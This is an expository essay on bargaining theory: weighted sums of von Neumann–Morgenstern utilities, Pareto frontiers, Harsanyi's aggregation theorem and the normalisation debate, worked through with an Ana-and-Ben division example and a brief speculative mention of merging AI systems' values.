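# Weighted sums of utility functions as a model of bargaining, and what equity between the agents then means

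## Agents, utilities and the agreements open to them

Bargaining theory studies how agents with different aims settle on a course of action that all of them must accept. An agent can be a person, a firm, a state or, in some recent work, a machine. A common model treats the group, such as an employer and a labour union agreeing on a contract, as if it were a single agent with one objective. Each member has a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much that member wants it. The group multiplies each member's number by a weight, adds the results and picks the outcome with the highest total. Game theorists use this model to describe agreements, and welfare economists use the same formula to judge policies that affect many people.

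The utilities in the weighted sum have no natural zero or unit, so a weight of one half does not by itself determine how much an agent will get.

### Utility over lotteries

In decision theory, a lottery is any prospect whose possible results have known probabilities. A man who will receive a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin holds a lottery, and so, trivially, does a man who is certain to receive the Buick. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern constructed utility numbers from an agent's preferences among lotteries, and most bargaining theory has used their construction since.

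Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, put the requirements into five assumptions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its comparisons are transitive: if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. A chance mixture of two equally good prospects is as good as either of them. If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Finally, replacing one prospect inside a larger lottery with an equally good one leaves the larger lottery as good as before. An agent that meets these conditions has a utility function u with two properties. The number u(A) is larger than u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B, and

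u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B),

where pA + (1 − p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The right-hand side is the lottery's expected utility.

Averaging utilities requires more information than a ranking of outcomes provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two even gambles, one with prizes numbered 2 and 4, which average 3, and another with prizes numbered 0 and 5, which average 2.5. If the numbers express only an order, the top prize could be numbered 10 instead of 5, and the second gamble would then have the higher average. Preferences over lotteries remove this ambiguity because they show how far apart the outcomes are in utility.

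Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can place Bangkok between the other two by offering her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raising the chance of Cardiff until she no longer cares whether she gets the lottery or Bangkok. Suppose that happens at a chance of 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok must have utility 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Her preferences don't require the values 0 and 1, however. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, then Bangkok has utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The new utilities are u′ = 4u + 1, where u is the old utility, and they lead to the same choice between any two lotteries.

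In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Changing b moves the zero and changing a changes the unit, much as the same temperature has different values in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratio between two differences in utility, here the 3/4, stays the same under every such change.

Two travellers can rank every lottery the same way and still have different amounts at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the three cities might range from a living hell to a dream come true for one traveller, and from bad to quite bad for the other. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, likewise observed that identical preferences among uncertain prospects do not fix the zero points and scales of two people's utility functions. He also conceded that real people sometimes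 break the rules used to construct these functions, for example from a love of danger, and suggested using instead the preferences they would have under ideal conditions. Bargaining theory mostly assumes that agents obey the rules.

### The feasible set and its frontier

If two agents each have a utility function, every outcome corresponds to a point on a graph, with the first agent's utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. The feasible set is the set of all points the agents can reach together, including through lotteries over outcomes.

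Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Each object has a utility for each man, and the utility of a bundle is the sum over its objects. If Bill trades everything but the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, he gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on Nash's numbers. If Jack keeps the knife and the rest of the deal is unchanged, Bill gains 6 and Jack gains 7. The objects are indivisible, so the possible barters are scattered points, and none gives Bill at least 9 and Jack at least 6. But if they make the first trade and toss a fair coin to decide who gets the knife, Bill's expected gain is 9 and Jack's is 6.

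Lotteries between outcomes fill the gaps in the feasible set. Each agent's expected utility from a lottery between two outcomes is an average of its utilities from them, weighted by the odds, so the lottery's point lies on the straight line between the two outcomes' points. By varying the odds, the agents can reach every point on that line segment. The feasible set is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the entire segment between any two of its points. *Bargaining Solutions* (Demuynck, 2026) gives the standard definition of a bargaining problem as a convex, closed and bounded set of utility pairs, together with a point for what happens if the talks fail. Because the set is closed and bounded, any continuous objective, including a weighted sum of utilities, reaches its maximum somewhere in it.

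The same device works when the agents are choosing instructions for a machine. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players who build one machine to act for both, and assumes that it can draw a random number at the outset and use it to choose one of two policies permanently. The permanence matters because a lottery enlarges the set of agreements only if the agents abide by the draw after one of them has lost it.

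Most of the feasible set is of little interest to the agents, because both could do better from any point in its interior. That leaves the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which is the set of feasible utility combinations at which no agent can gain without another losing. Some definitions are slightly weaker. Nash rules out only points from which both agents could gain, and Critch's definition of a Pareto optimal policy has the same effect. The definitions differ where the edge of the set is exactly vertical or horizontal. One agent could gain there without the other losing, so only the weaker definition includes those points.

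An outcome can be on the frontier and still be unacceptable to one of the agents. If Bill took all nine objects, he would gain 22 and Jack would lose 6. That point is on the frontier because any other division gives Bill less, but Jack would refuse and keep his own objects. The utilities that the agents get if they reach no agreement form the disagreement point, and an agent has no reason to accept a deal that gives it less than its disagreement utility. Nash sets both agents' utilities to zero at this point, which fixes b and leaves only the unit of each utility function to choose. He considers only the case in which neither agent can affect the other without the other's consent. When the agents can hurt each other, they also compete over where the disagreement point lies.

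One more term is needed, and it has two uses that are easy to run together. A convex combination is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. A lottery produces a convex combination of outcomes, with the probabilities as its weights, and the result is a point in the feasible set. A group can also form a convex combination of utility functions,

w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, with w between 0 and 1,

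and the result is an objective by which to rank the points. In bargaining, "the weights" nearly always means the w and 1 − w of the joint objective. That they sum to one is only a convention. As Harsanyi remarks of the weighted mean and the weighted sum, the two differ by an irrelevant constant: a group that maximises 3u₁ + u₂ chooses just as it would with weights of 3/4 and 1/4.

### Ana and Ben

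Ana and Ben divide one unit of a good. Ana gets x and Ben gets 1 − x, and if they cannot agree, neither gets anything. Each cares only about their own share. (Utility functions in general have no such restriction, and can include concern for other people.) A share of size s gives its owner the utility

s^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log s when γ = 1.

The curvature γ, which is zero or positive, controls how fast marginal utility (the value of a little more) falls as the share s grows. Marginal utility equals s^(−γ), so doubling the share divides marginal utility by 2^γ. With γ = 0, marginal utility never falls and utility equals the share. With γ = 1, marginal utility halves at each doubling, and with γ = 2 it drops to a quarter. The logarithm belongs to the same family, as the case γ = 1. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−γ) from the formula only moves the zero of utility, and the result approaches log s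 as γ approaches 1.

Because these are utilities over lotteries, their curvature also measures risk aversion. If Ana had an even chance of getting the whole unit or nothing, she would exchange it for as little as half the unit at γ = 0 and a quarter at γ = 1/2. At γ = 1 or above, she would accept any certain positive amount, since her utility falls without limit as her share approaches zero. For these values of γ, the outcome in which neither agent gets anything has no finite utility and the feasible set is unbounded, so any use of the disagreement point requires that each agent receive something if they fail to agree.

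We take γ = 1/2 for convenience. The formula then gives 2√s, which we can halve because the unit of utility is arbitrary. Ana's utility is then √x and Ben's is √(1−x).

| Ana's share x | Ana's utility √x | Ben's utility √(1−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squares of the two utilities add up to x + (1 − x) = 1, so the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1 around the disagreement point at the origin. It starts at the top of the vertical axis, where Ben has everything, and is almost level at first, because the first tenth of the good raises Ana's utility by 0.32 and lowers Ben's by only 0.05. It then steepens, crosses the diagonal at the equal split, and meets the horizontal axis at a right angle where Ana has everything. Lotteries over these divisions and the outcome where neither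 agent gets anything fill in the quarter disc beneath the arc.

If the good were indivisible, Ana and Ben could only draw lots for it, and the frontier would be the straight line between the two ends of the arc. An even draw gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, while half the good gives each 0.71, so both would rather split the good than draw lots. With γ = 0, the frontier is that same straight line even when the good is divisible, and they are indifferent between the two methods.

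The arc is circular only because of the choice of units. If Ana had kept the utility 2√x while Ben used √(1−x), the arc would be a quarter of an ellipse, twice as wide as it is high, and would represent the same divisions of the good.

### Where the model came from

The graph comes from Nash, who asked in 1950 what two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill and fully informed about each other's tastes, should each expect from a deal. His rule multiplies their gains, so it has no explicit weights. The weighted sum came from welfare economics, where Harsanyi in 1955 gave conditions under which a social ranking of outcomes must take that form. Later writers applied the sum to agents that share a machine or merge into one. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that makes decisions for several principals with different utility functions. Critch's examples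 range from two nations that deploy a powerful AI system together to a couple who buy one domestic robot. Writers on the forum LessWrong discuss a more speculative idea called *values handshakes*, in which two superintelligent AI systems that could each foresee the result of a war might skip it and merge into a successor with both sets of values, weighted by the two systems' strength, say 60 to 40. *Gains from trade*, an essay from the same circle, makes the simpler proposal that agents who meet should fix a common scale for their utility functions and add them.

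All these proposals leave the choice of weights to be explained. Ana and Ben can easily agree to stay on the arc, but it includes every value of x from 0 to 1, and each step along it helps one of them and hurts the other. A pair of weights would pick out a point. Which weights should two agents accept, given that either could double the unit of their own utility function without changing any of their preferences? And how much of the good would Ana receive if her weight were 0.6?

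## Why efficient agreement takes the form of a weighted sum

Two easily confused results connect efficiency with weighted sums. The supporting-line result concerns a single agreement. It requires only that the feasible set be convex, and it shows that whichever point of the frontier Ana and Ben settle on, some pair of weights makes that point maximise the weighted sum of their utilities. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a group's ranking of all lotteries, including choices it will never face, and gives conditions under which one set of weights must account for the whole ranking. One condition is that the group itself maximises expected utility, which is a strong assumption for two people who only want to divide a good.

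### The supporting line

Let p be a point on the Pareto frontier of a convex feasible set, with utilities p₁ and p₂ for the two agents. Above and to the right of p lies a quadrant of points that both agents would prefer. If any of them were feasible, p would not be on the frontier. The feasible set and the quadrant are therefore two convex sets with no point in common, and a standard theorem of geometry guarantees that some straight line has one set on each side. This line must pass through p, which belongs to the feasible set and is also the corner of the quadrant. Its equation is

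w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are not both zero. We choose their signs so that the left-hand side is never larger than the right-hand side anywhere in the feasible set, and never smaller anywhere in the quadrant.

Neither number can then be negative. If w₁ were negative, a point far enough to the right in the quadrant would make the left-hand side smaller than the right-hand side. So w₁ and w₂ can serve as weights, and no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than p. The same argument works for three agents, with a plane in place of the line, and for more than three, with a hyperplane.

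Ana and Ben's frontier is a quarter circle, and a tangent to a circle is perpendicular to the radius. The weights at each point of the arc are therefore in the same proportion as the two utilities. If Ana gets a quarter of the good, the utilities are 0.50 for her and 0.87 for Ben, which gives weights of 0.37 and 0.63 once we scale them to sum to one. The equal split has equal weights. We call weights recovered from an outcome in this way its implied weights. Their ratio is an exchange rate between the two utilities. When Ana has a quarter of the good, a small step along the arc loses Ben about 0.58 units of utility for each unit that Ana gains, which is the ratio of her weight to his.

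An agreement implies the same weights however the parties reached it. Ana and Ben may not have used weights, and Ana may have ended up with a quarter because Ben was stubborn.

*Total utilitarianism is fine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an argument for the converse. If every weight is positive, any outcome that maximises the weighted sum is efficient, because a change that helped one agent without hurting another would raise the sum. The argument fails if a weight is zero. Suppose Ana has no use for more than 0.6 of the good, and the group puts all the weight on her. Giving 0.6 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben maximises the sum, but so does giving 0.6 to Ana and throwing the rest away, which is inefficient.

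But we can't ban zero weights, because some efficient points require them. At the top of the original arc, Ben has the whole good. The arc is level there, so its only supporting line is horizontal and gives Ana a weight of zero. If Ana had any positive weight, however small, the group would give her some of the good, because √x rises infinitely steeply at x = 0. So maximising a sum with positive weights always gives an efficient point, but some efficient points can be reached only with a zero weight. This exception disappears if the agents choose among lotteries over a finite number of outcomes. The feasible set is then a polygon, and every point on its Pareto frontier maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

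### Outcomes that no weights select

The proof relied on convexity, and without lotteries the feasible set may not be convex. For example, Ana and Ben might inherit a piano. If one of them keeps it, the owner gets a utility of 1 and the other gets 0. If they sell it at a poor price and share the money, each gets 0.4. The possible outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

If these are the only options, the sale is efficient, because giving the piano to either agent instead would lower the other's utility by 0.4. Yet the sale doesn't maximize the weighted sum for any choice of weights. With weights w and 1 − w, the sum is 0.4 for the sale and at least 0.5 for giving the piano to the agent with the larger weight. On the graph, the sale lies below the line joining the other two outcomes, so any straight line through the sale leaves at least one of them on the better side.

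If Ana and Ben toss a coin for the piano, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer the toss to the sale. The sale is therefore inefficient once lotteries are available, and there is no reason to want weights that select it. But if they would not honour the result of the toss, the sale remains efficient and a weighted sum cannot describe their choice. However, a rule that maximises the smaller of the two utilities does select the sale, and *Total utilitarianism is fine* notes that a suitably weighted version of this rule can reach any efficient outcome.

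If a better buyer appears and a sale gives each agent 0.7, both prefer the sale to the coin toss, and (0.7, 0.7) becomes a corner of the feasible set, where two straight edges meet. Its weighted sum is 0.7 whatever the weights. This is at least as high as both w and 1 − w for every w from 0.3 to 0.7, so all these weights imply the same outcome. An efficient point on a convex frontier has exactly one tangent line only where the frontier is smooth, although the post claims that every such point does.

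A flat frontier has the opposite problem. If nobody will buy the piano, the frontier is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), as for any indivisible good. With equal weights, every point on this line has the same weighted sum, so the weights don't determine the odds of the draw. With any other weights, the sum is highest when the agent with the larger weight gets the piano outright.

### Harsanyi's theorem

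Maximising a weighted sum is only one of the objectives that would bring Ana and Ben to a particular point. They would divide their original good equally if they maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities, the product of their utilities, or the smaller of their two utilities. We can't tell from a single choice which objective they are using, so we have to look at how the group ranks many prospects and whether its weights stay the same across comparisons.

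If weights vary from one option to another, a group can act against the wishes of all its members. The discussion beneath *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post about how an AI system might combine people's preferences, gives an example. Alice values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15. Bob values them at 100 and 150. Because prostate cancer largely affects men and breast cancer women, the group doubles Bob's weight for the prostate cure and Alice's for the breast cure. The prostate cure then scores 10 + 200 = 210 and the breast cure scores 30 + 150 = 180, so the group chooses the prostate cure even though both members value the breast cure more.

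In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi gave conditions that force the weights to stay fixed. Every member has preferences over lotteries that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern assumptions, and so does the group. The remaining condition, Pareto indifference, requires the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. If U₁ to Uₙ are the members' utility functions and W is the group's, it follows that

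W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

with the same numbers a₁ to aₙ and b for every lottery.

Indifference and expected utility lead to addition, but it is not obvious why. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* quotes the philosopher John Broome's remark that the additive structure "arises from the mathematics, in a not very intuitive fashion". With two members, though, the argument takes only three steps.

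If Ana gets the same expected utility from two lotteries, and Ben does too, then both are indifferent between the lotteries. The group must then be indifferent as well, so W has the same value for both lotteries. W therefore depends on a lottery only through the pair of expected utilities (u₁, u₂) it gives Ana and Ben, and we can write it as a function f(u₁, u₂). Economists call this property welfarism, meaning that only the utilities an outcome brings matter to the group. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, argue that the theorem is best seen as a result about welfarism.

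The function f also respects mixtures. If a lottery yields one prospect with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, each member's utility from it is the corresponding average, because the members maximise expected utility. The group's utility is the same kind of average, because the group maximises expected utility as well. For any two feasible utility pairs u and v, this gives

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) = λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v).

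We still need to show that f is a weighted sum. Let W be zero at (0, 0), where neither Ana nor Ben gets anything. When only Ana gets something, the utility pair (u₁, 0) is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 0), so f(u₁, 0) = a₁u₁, where a₁ = f(1, 0). Similarly, f(0, u₂) = a₂u₂. The point (u₁/2, u₂/2) is halfway between (u₁, 0) and (0, u₂), so f equals (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂)/2 there. It is also halfway between (0, 0) and (u₁, u₂), so f equals f(u₁, u₂)/2 there. These two values are equal, so f(u₁, u₂) = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂.

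This version is short because Ana and Ben's feasible set contains every point the proof uses. A general proof takes more care. Peitler and Schlag (2024) write in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* that Harsanyi's own proof contains a mistake, which led later writers to supply other proofs. d'Aspremont and Mongin write that Harsanyi tacitly assumed that each member cares about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent, and that Zoltan Domotor and Kim Border showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

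*Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a proof for any finite number of outcomes that also does without it. Write each utility function as a vector with one entry per outcome, and suppose that the group's vector is not a combination of the members' vectors and the constant vector (1, …, 1). It then has a leftover part, r, that is perpendicular to all of those vectors. Start from the lottery in which every outcome is equally likely, and add a small positive multiple of r to the probabilities. They still sum to one because r is perpendicular to the constant vector, and no member's expected utility changes because r is perpendicular to the members' vectors. But the group's expected utility rises, so the group prefers the new lottery while every member is indifferent, which contradicts Pareto indifference.

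### The signs of the weights, and when they are unique

Pareto indifference alone permits some very unattractive groups. Hänni points out that a group satisfies it even if its utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities. Such a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, but it prefers outcomes with lower total utility.

Stronger conditions on unanimity exclude this. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, by Pivato, condenses results that the economist John Weymark published in 1991. If the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, the weights can be non-negative. If the group also strictly prefers one lottery to another whenever at least one member does and no member has the opposite preference, the weights can be positive. For example, if a change makes Ana better off and leaves Ben equally well off, the group's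 utility changes by a₁ times Ana's gain. The first condition requires that the group's utility not fall, so a₁ cannot be negative, and the second requires that it rise, so a₁ must be positive.

When there are more members and fewer convenient comparisons, Hänni again uses the geometry of the supporting line. If the group's vector lay outside the set of all non-negatively weighted sums of the members' vectors, a hyperplane would separate it from that set. Shifting the probabilities in the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane would then be a change that the group opposed but no member did.

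Pareto indifference requires a group to be indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Some readers will find it hard to see why, since a group preference would seem to do the members no harm. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* derives the condition from a demand that is harder to refuse, that the group prefer A to B whenever every member does. The derivation also needs one pair of prospects, C and D, such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose all members are indifferent between A and B. If a small chance of C is mixed into A and an equal chance of D into B, everyone prefers the mixture that contains A, so the group must prefer it too. This holds however small the chance is, so by continuity the group can't prefer B to A. Mixing C into B and D into A shows that it can't prefer A to B either. If the members are two agents with exactly opposed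 preferences, no such C and D exist, and the demand doesn't constrain the group's preferences.

Even when every condition holds, it may not be possible to infer the group's weights from its preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben divide their good without wasting any, and γ = 0, so that utility equals the share. Ben's utility is then always one minus Ana's. Every w above 1/2 produces the same ranking, in which more for Ana is better, so we can't tell from the group's choices whether her weight is 0.51 or 0.99. If waste is possible, we can tell from some choices, such as one between giving Ana half the good while wasting the rest and giving Ben all of it. At w = 0.51 these prospects score 0.255 and 0.49, so the group prefers to give Ben the good. At w = 0.99 they score 0.495 and 0.01, so it prefers to give Ana half and waste the rest.

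Waste helps because it creates comparisons that matter to only one member. Pivato gives the general condition, called independent prospects, which requires that for each member there are two lotteries such that this member prefers one and everyone else is indifferent between them. The weights are then unique up to a common factor. Without this condition, one member's utility function may be a combination of the others', and the group can shift weight between them without changing its ranking. For instance, if two members have identical utility functions, only the total of their two weights matters. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) handles such overlaps in its proof by selecting a subset of members whose utility functions are independent and expressing everyone else's in terms of theirs.

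### Should the group maximise expected utility?

Harsanyi's theorem poses the greatest difficulty for groups that value equality for its own sake. In the example of the piano and the poor price, such a group might define its utility from an outcome as the sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities minus half the gap between them. Giving the piano to either of them scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a coin toss also scores 0.5. Selling it scores 0.8, so the group sells, although both members would rather toss for it. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this kind of conflict to argue against any separate term for equality.

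Ana and Ben could instead subtract half the gap between their expected utilities. The coin toss has no such gap, so it scores 1 and beats the sale. The group now respects its members' unanimous preference, but it no longer maximises expected utility, because it values the toss above both of its possible results. An expected-utility maximiser always places a lottery between its best and worst results. Nash's rule of multiplying gains also ranks the toss above both results, since assigning the piano to either agent gives a product of 0 and tossing for it gives 0.25. Peitler and Schlag observe that Nash's solution can't be interpreted as the top choice of a group whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

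A commenter beneath the same LessWrong post describes two agents for whom this matters. One gets a utility of 1 if 90 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other if 90 per cent becomes staples. Each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. Every certain outcome leaves at least one of them with zero, which is worse than fighting, while an even lottery gives both 0.5. But a merged agent that maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer the lottery to both paperclips and staples. The two could toss a coin themselves and then build an agent with the winner's goals. The commenter objects that they would then have already done the bargaining, and the agent they build would not embody their joint preferences. That is fair, though it's less of a problem for agents who only want an efficient outcome and can commit to the toss.

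Two bargainers have no obvious need for joint preferences in Harsanyi's sense, and whether a group should satisfy the independence assumption behind expected utility is partly a dispute about fairness. But efficiency can give fixed weights without any assumption about the group's preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben agree at the outset on a plan for every situation that may arise. Lotteries between plans make the set of expected utilities convex, so by the supporting-line result any efficient plan maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities. If they assign the same probabilities to the situations, this sum splits into one term per situation, and the plan must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities in every situation that has a positive probability. This argument requires commitment and shared beliefs, though differing beliefs are also a problem for Harsanyi's theorem.

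*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that the theorem still holds approximately when the group departs slightly from unanimity. Nascimento allows the group's utility from x to be lower than its utility from y by at most ε, even when every member finds x at least as good as y. The group's utility function is then within ε/2 of a fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, for every lottery.

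The equality-minded group with the piano illustrates the bound if we add the possibility that the piano burns, which has a utility of 0 for Ana, Ben and the group. A lottery that gives the piano to each of them with probability 0.4, and burns it with probability 0.2, has the same expected utility for both as the sale. The group assigns a utility of 0.4 to this lottery and 0.8 to the sale, and this difference of 0.4 is its largest violation. The function 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ + 0.2 is never more than 0.2 away from the group's utility. But 0.2 is a quarter of the difference in utility between the group's best and worst outcomes, so such a bound is informative only if ε is small compared with that difference.

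Members' utilities may also be less definite than the theorem requires. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, give each member a set of possible utility functions, either because the member is undecided or the planner can't find out which function is right. A prospect then has a range of possible utilities for each member, and the range for a mixture need not be the average of the ranges for its parts. The step from mixtures to addition no longer works, and many more rules satisfy the unanimity conditions, including some that use several sets of weights at once.

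Neither result gives the values of the weights without further conditions. The supporting-line result recovers them from an agreement that the agents have already chosen, and Harsanyi's theorem recovers them from preferences that the group already has. Some later versions of the theorem add conditions that determine the weights. D'Aspremont and Mongin add anonymity, which requires the group to be indifferent when members exchange utility levels, and all the weights must then be equal. Equal weights mean little, though, until something fixes the units of utility. Peitler and Schlag's axioms give everyone the same weight and fix the units by setting each person's utility to 0 at the worst alternative and 1 at the best. Amartya Sen, whose criticism Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) discuss, considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted an argument for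 utilitarianism to determine the weights independently of the utility functions they multiply. In Harsanyi's setting, the weights depend on the units of those functions. If Ana doubles all her utility numbers, the group's ranking stays the same only if her weight is halved.

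## What a weight means without a common scale of utility

With equal weights on √x and √(1−x), Ana and Ben each get half of the good. If Ana then multiplies all her utility numbers by ten and the weights stay equal, the sum becomes 10√x + √(1−x), and its maximum gives her 99 per cent of the good. She would also get 99 per cent if she kept her old numbers and the group multiplied her weight by ten, because

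w · (10u) = (10w) · u.

The group's choice depends only on the product of each agent's weight and utility, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until the agents fix their units. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, treats the gap between an agent's highest and lowest utility as the agent's weight, so choosing a utility function for Ana also chooses her weight. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, add that if two agents' utilities are in different units, the weights need units too. Ana's weight then converts her utility into another unit, as a price per kilogram converts kilograms into money.

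A normalisation is a rule that fixes the zero and unit of every utility function so that we can add them. The zero does not affect which outcome has the highest total, since adding a constant to one agent's utilities changes every outcome's total by the same amount. But dividing Ana's utilities by a number has the same effect as dividing her weight by it, so anyone who proposes a normalisation is also proposing weights.

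### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi regarded his theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Sen objected that the theorem concerns a different total. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him calling it "primarily a representation theorem". Ana's utility numbers come from her choices among lotteries, so they may reflect her attitude to risk as well as how much each outcome benefits her. Suppose that Ana's and Ben's welfare is equal to their shares, and that the square roots in their utility functions express only a dislike of risk. Total welfare is then 1 however they divide the good, so a utilitarian would have no preference among the divisions, but Harsanyi's sum with equal weights is largest at the equal split.

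Weymark added that even the form of the sum depends on a convention. If Ana's expected utility from a lottery is U, then U² ranks all lotteries in the same order, because U is never negative here. U² therefore describes her preferences just as well, although it isn't an average of the utilities of the possible results. If we describe both agents by V = U², Harsanyi's U₁ + U₂ becomes √V₁ + √V₂, which isn't a weighted sum of the V's.

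Harsanyi rejected Sen's objection in a 1977 reply, which Greaves quotes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. He supposed that Sen would judge policies by a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities but refuse to call those utilities welfare, and he called this an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves suggests that the two men disagreed about what gives a concept its content. Harsanyi may have accepted only quantities we can measure, as we can measure utility from choices under risk, while Sen relied on introspection to compare gains in welfare. Greaves thinks neither standard is tenable in general. She instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so there was no definite quantity that his utilities could have measured wrongly.

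Fleurbaey and Mongin defend him differently. They begin with a utilitarian observer who ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, w₁ + w₂, and who has not yet considered risk. They then assume that the observer can extend this ranking to lotteries while maximising expected utility and respecting the members' unanimous preferences. Since the observer ranks certain outcomes by total welfare, the observer's utility is some function f(w₁ + w₂). By Harsanyi's theorem, it is also a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities. Each of these utilities is an increasing function of that person's welfare, so, with the weights absorbed into the functions,

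f(w₁ + w₂) = f₁(w₁) + f₂(w₂).

If the functions are smooth, we can compare their slopes. A small rise in w₁ has the same effect on the left-hand side of this equation as an equal rise in w₂, so f₁ and f₂ must have the same slope at every combination of welfare levels. If w₁ and w₂ can vary independently, both slopes must be constant, so each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare, as Harsanyi needed.

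The observer who equates welfare with shares is indifferent between Ana having everything, Ben having everything and an equal split. If this observer maximises expected utility, they must also be indifferent between the equal split and a coin toss for the whole good. But Ana and Ben both prefer the split. So anyone who thinks that risk aversion is separate from welfare can still hold that view, but they must reject one of Harsanyi's premises, either expected utility for the group or respect for the members' unanimous preferences about risk.

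The weights remain undetermined in any case, since Fleurbaey and Mongin derive a weighted sum of welfare and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's theorem supports no more than that. Harsanyi held in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that the weights may have an objective basis or may rest on value judgments, depending on how much we know about the individuals. Agents who want only an efficient deal can ignore the question of welfare until one of them claims that a deal is fair because everyone's welfare counted equally.

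### Equal ranges

The simplest normalisation is the one in Peitler and Schlag's axioms, which runs from 0 to 1 for every agent:

(u − u_min)/(u_max − u_min).

Relative utilitarianism rescales each agent's utility to run from 0 to 1 and ranks outcomes by the sum. This is equivalent to weighting each agent's original utility function by 1/(u_max − u_min), where u_max and u_min are that agent's highest and lowest utilities.

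On the 0–1 scale, an agent's utility for an outcome is a probability, like the traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the difference between two such probabilities. They add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's conditions. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. If that strength is d, one person's gain adds w₁d to the group's total and the other's loss subtracts w₂d, so the total is unchanged only if w₁ = w₂.

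This condition gives equal weights only on the scale we use to measure strength. Karni and Weymark say their choice of scale is a normative judgment to treat people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, even when they don't. So when each traveller compares their own best and worst outcomes, one whose worst outcome is a living hell counts for no more than one whose worst outcome is a bad week.

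Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by weakening conditions that the economist Kenneth Arrow imposed on collective choice. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the group's ranking of some options depend only on how each member ranks those options. Brandl illustrates the problem with this condition using an example in which Alice assigns utilities of 1, 0 and h to three options, and Bob assigns them 0, 1 and h. Each person's ranking is the same for every h between 0 and 1, so Arrow's condition requires the group's ranking to be the same too. But the third option is almost as bad as their worst option for both when h is 0.01, and almost as good as their best option for both when h is 0.99.

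Dhillon and Mertens replace this condition with independence of redundant alternatives. The group may ignore an option only if some remaining option or lottery is exactly as good for every member. They also require monotonicity, which in Brandl's account means that if a group is indifferent between two prospects, a new member's preference breaks the tie. In Brandl's related theorem, monotonicity makes an agent's weight depend only on that agent's preferences, and independence of redundant options removes this dependence too. Anonymity then makes the weights equal. The 0–1 scale suits these conditions because, after redundant options are removed, each agent can still reach the utility levels of their best and worst outcomes.

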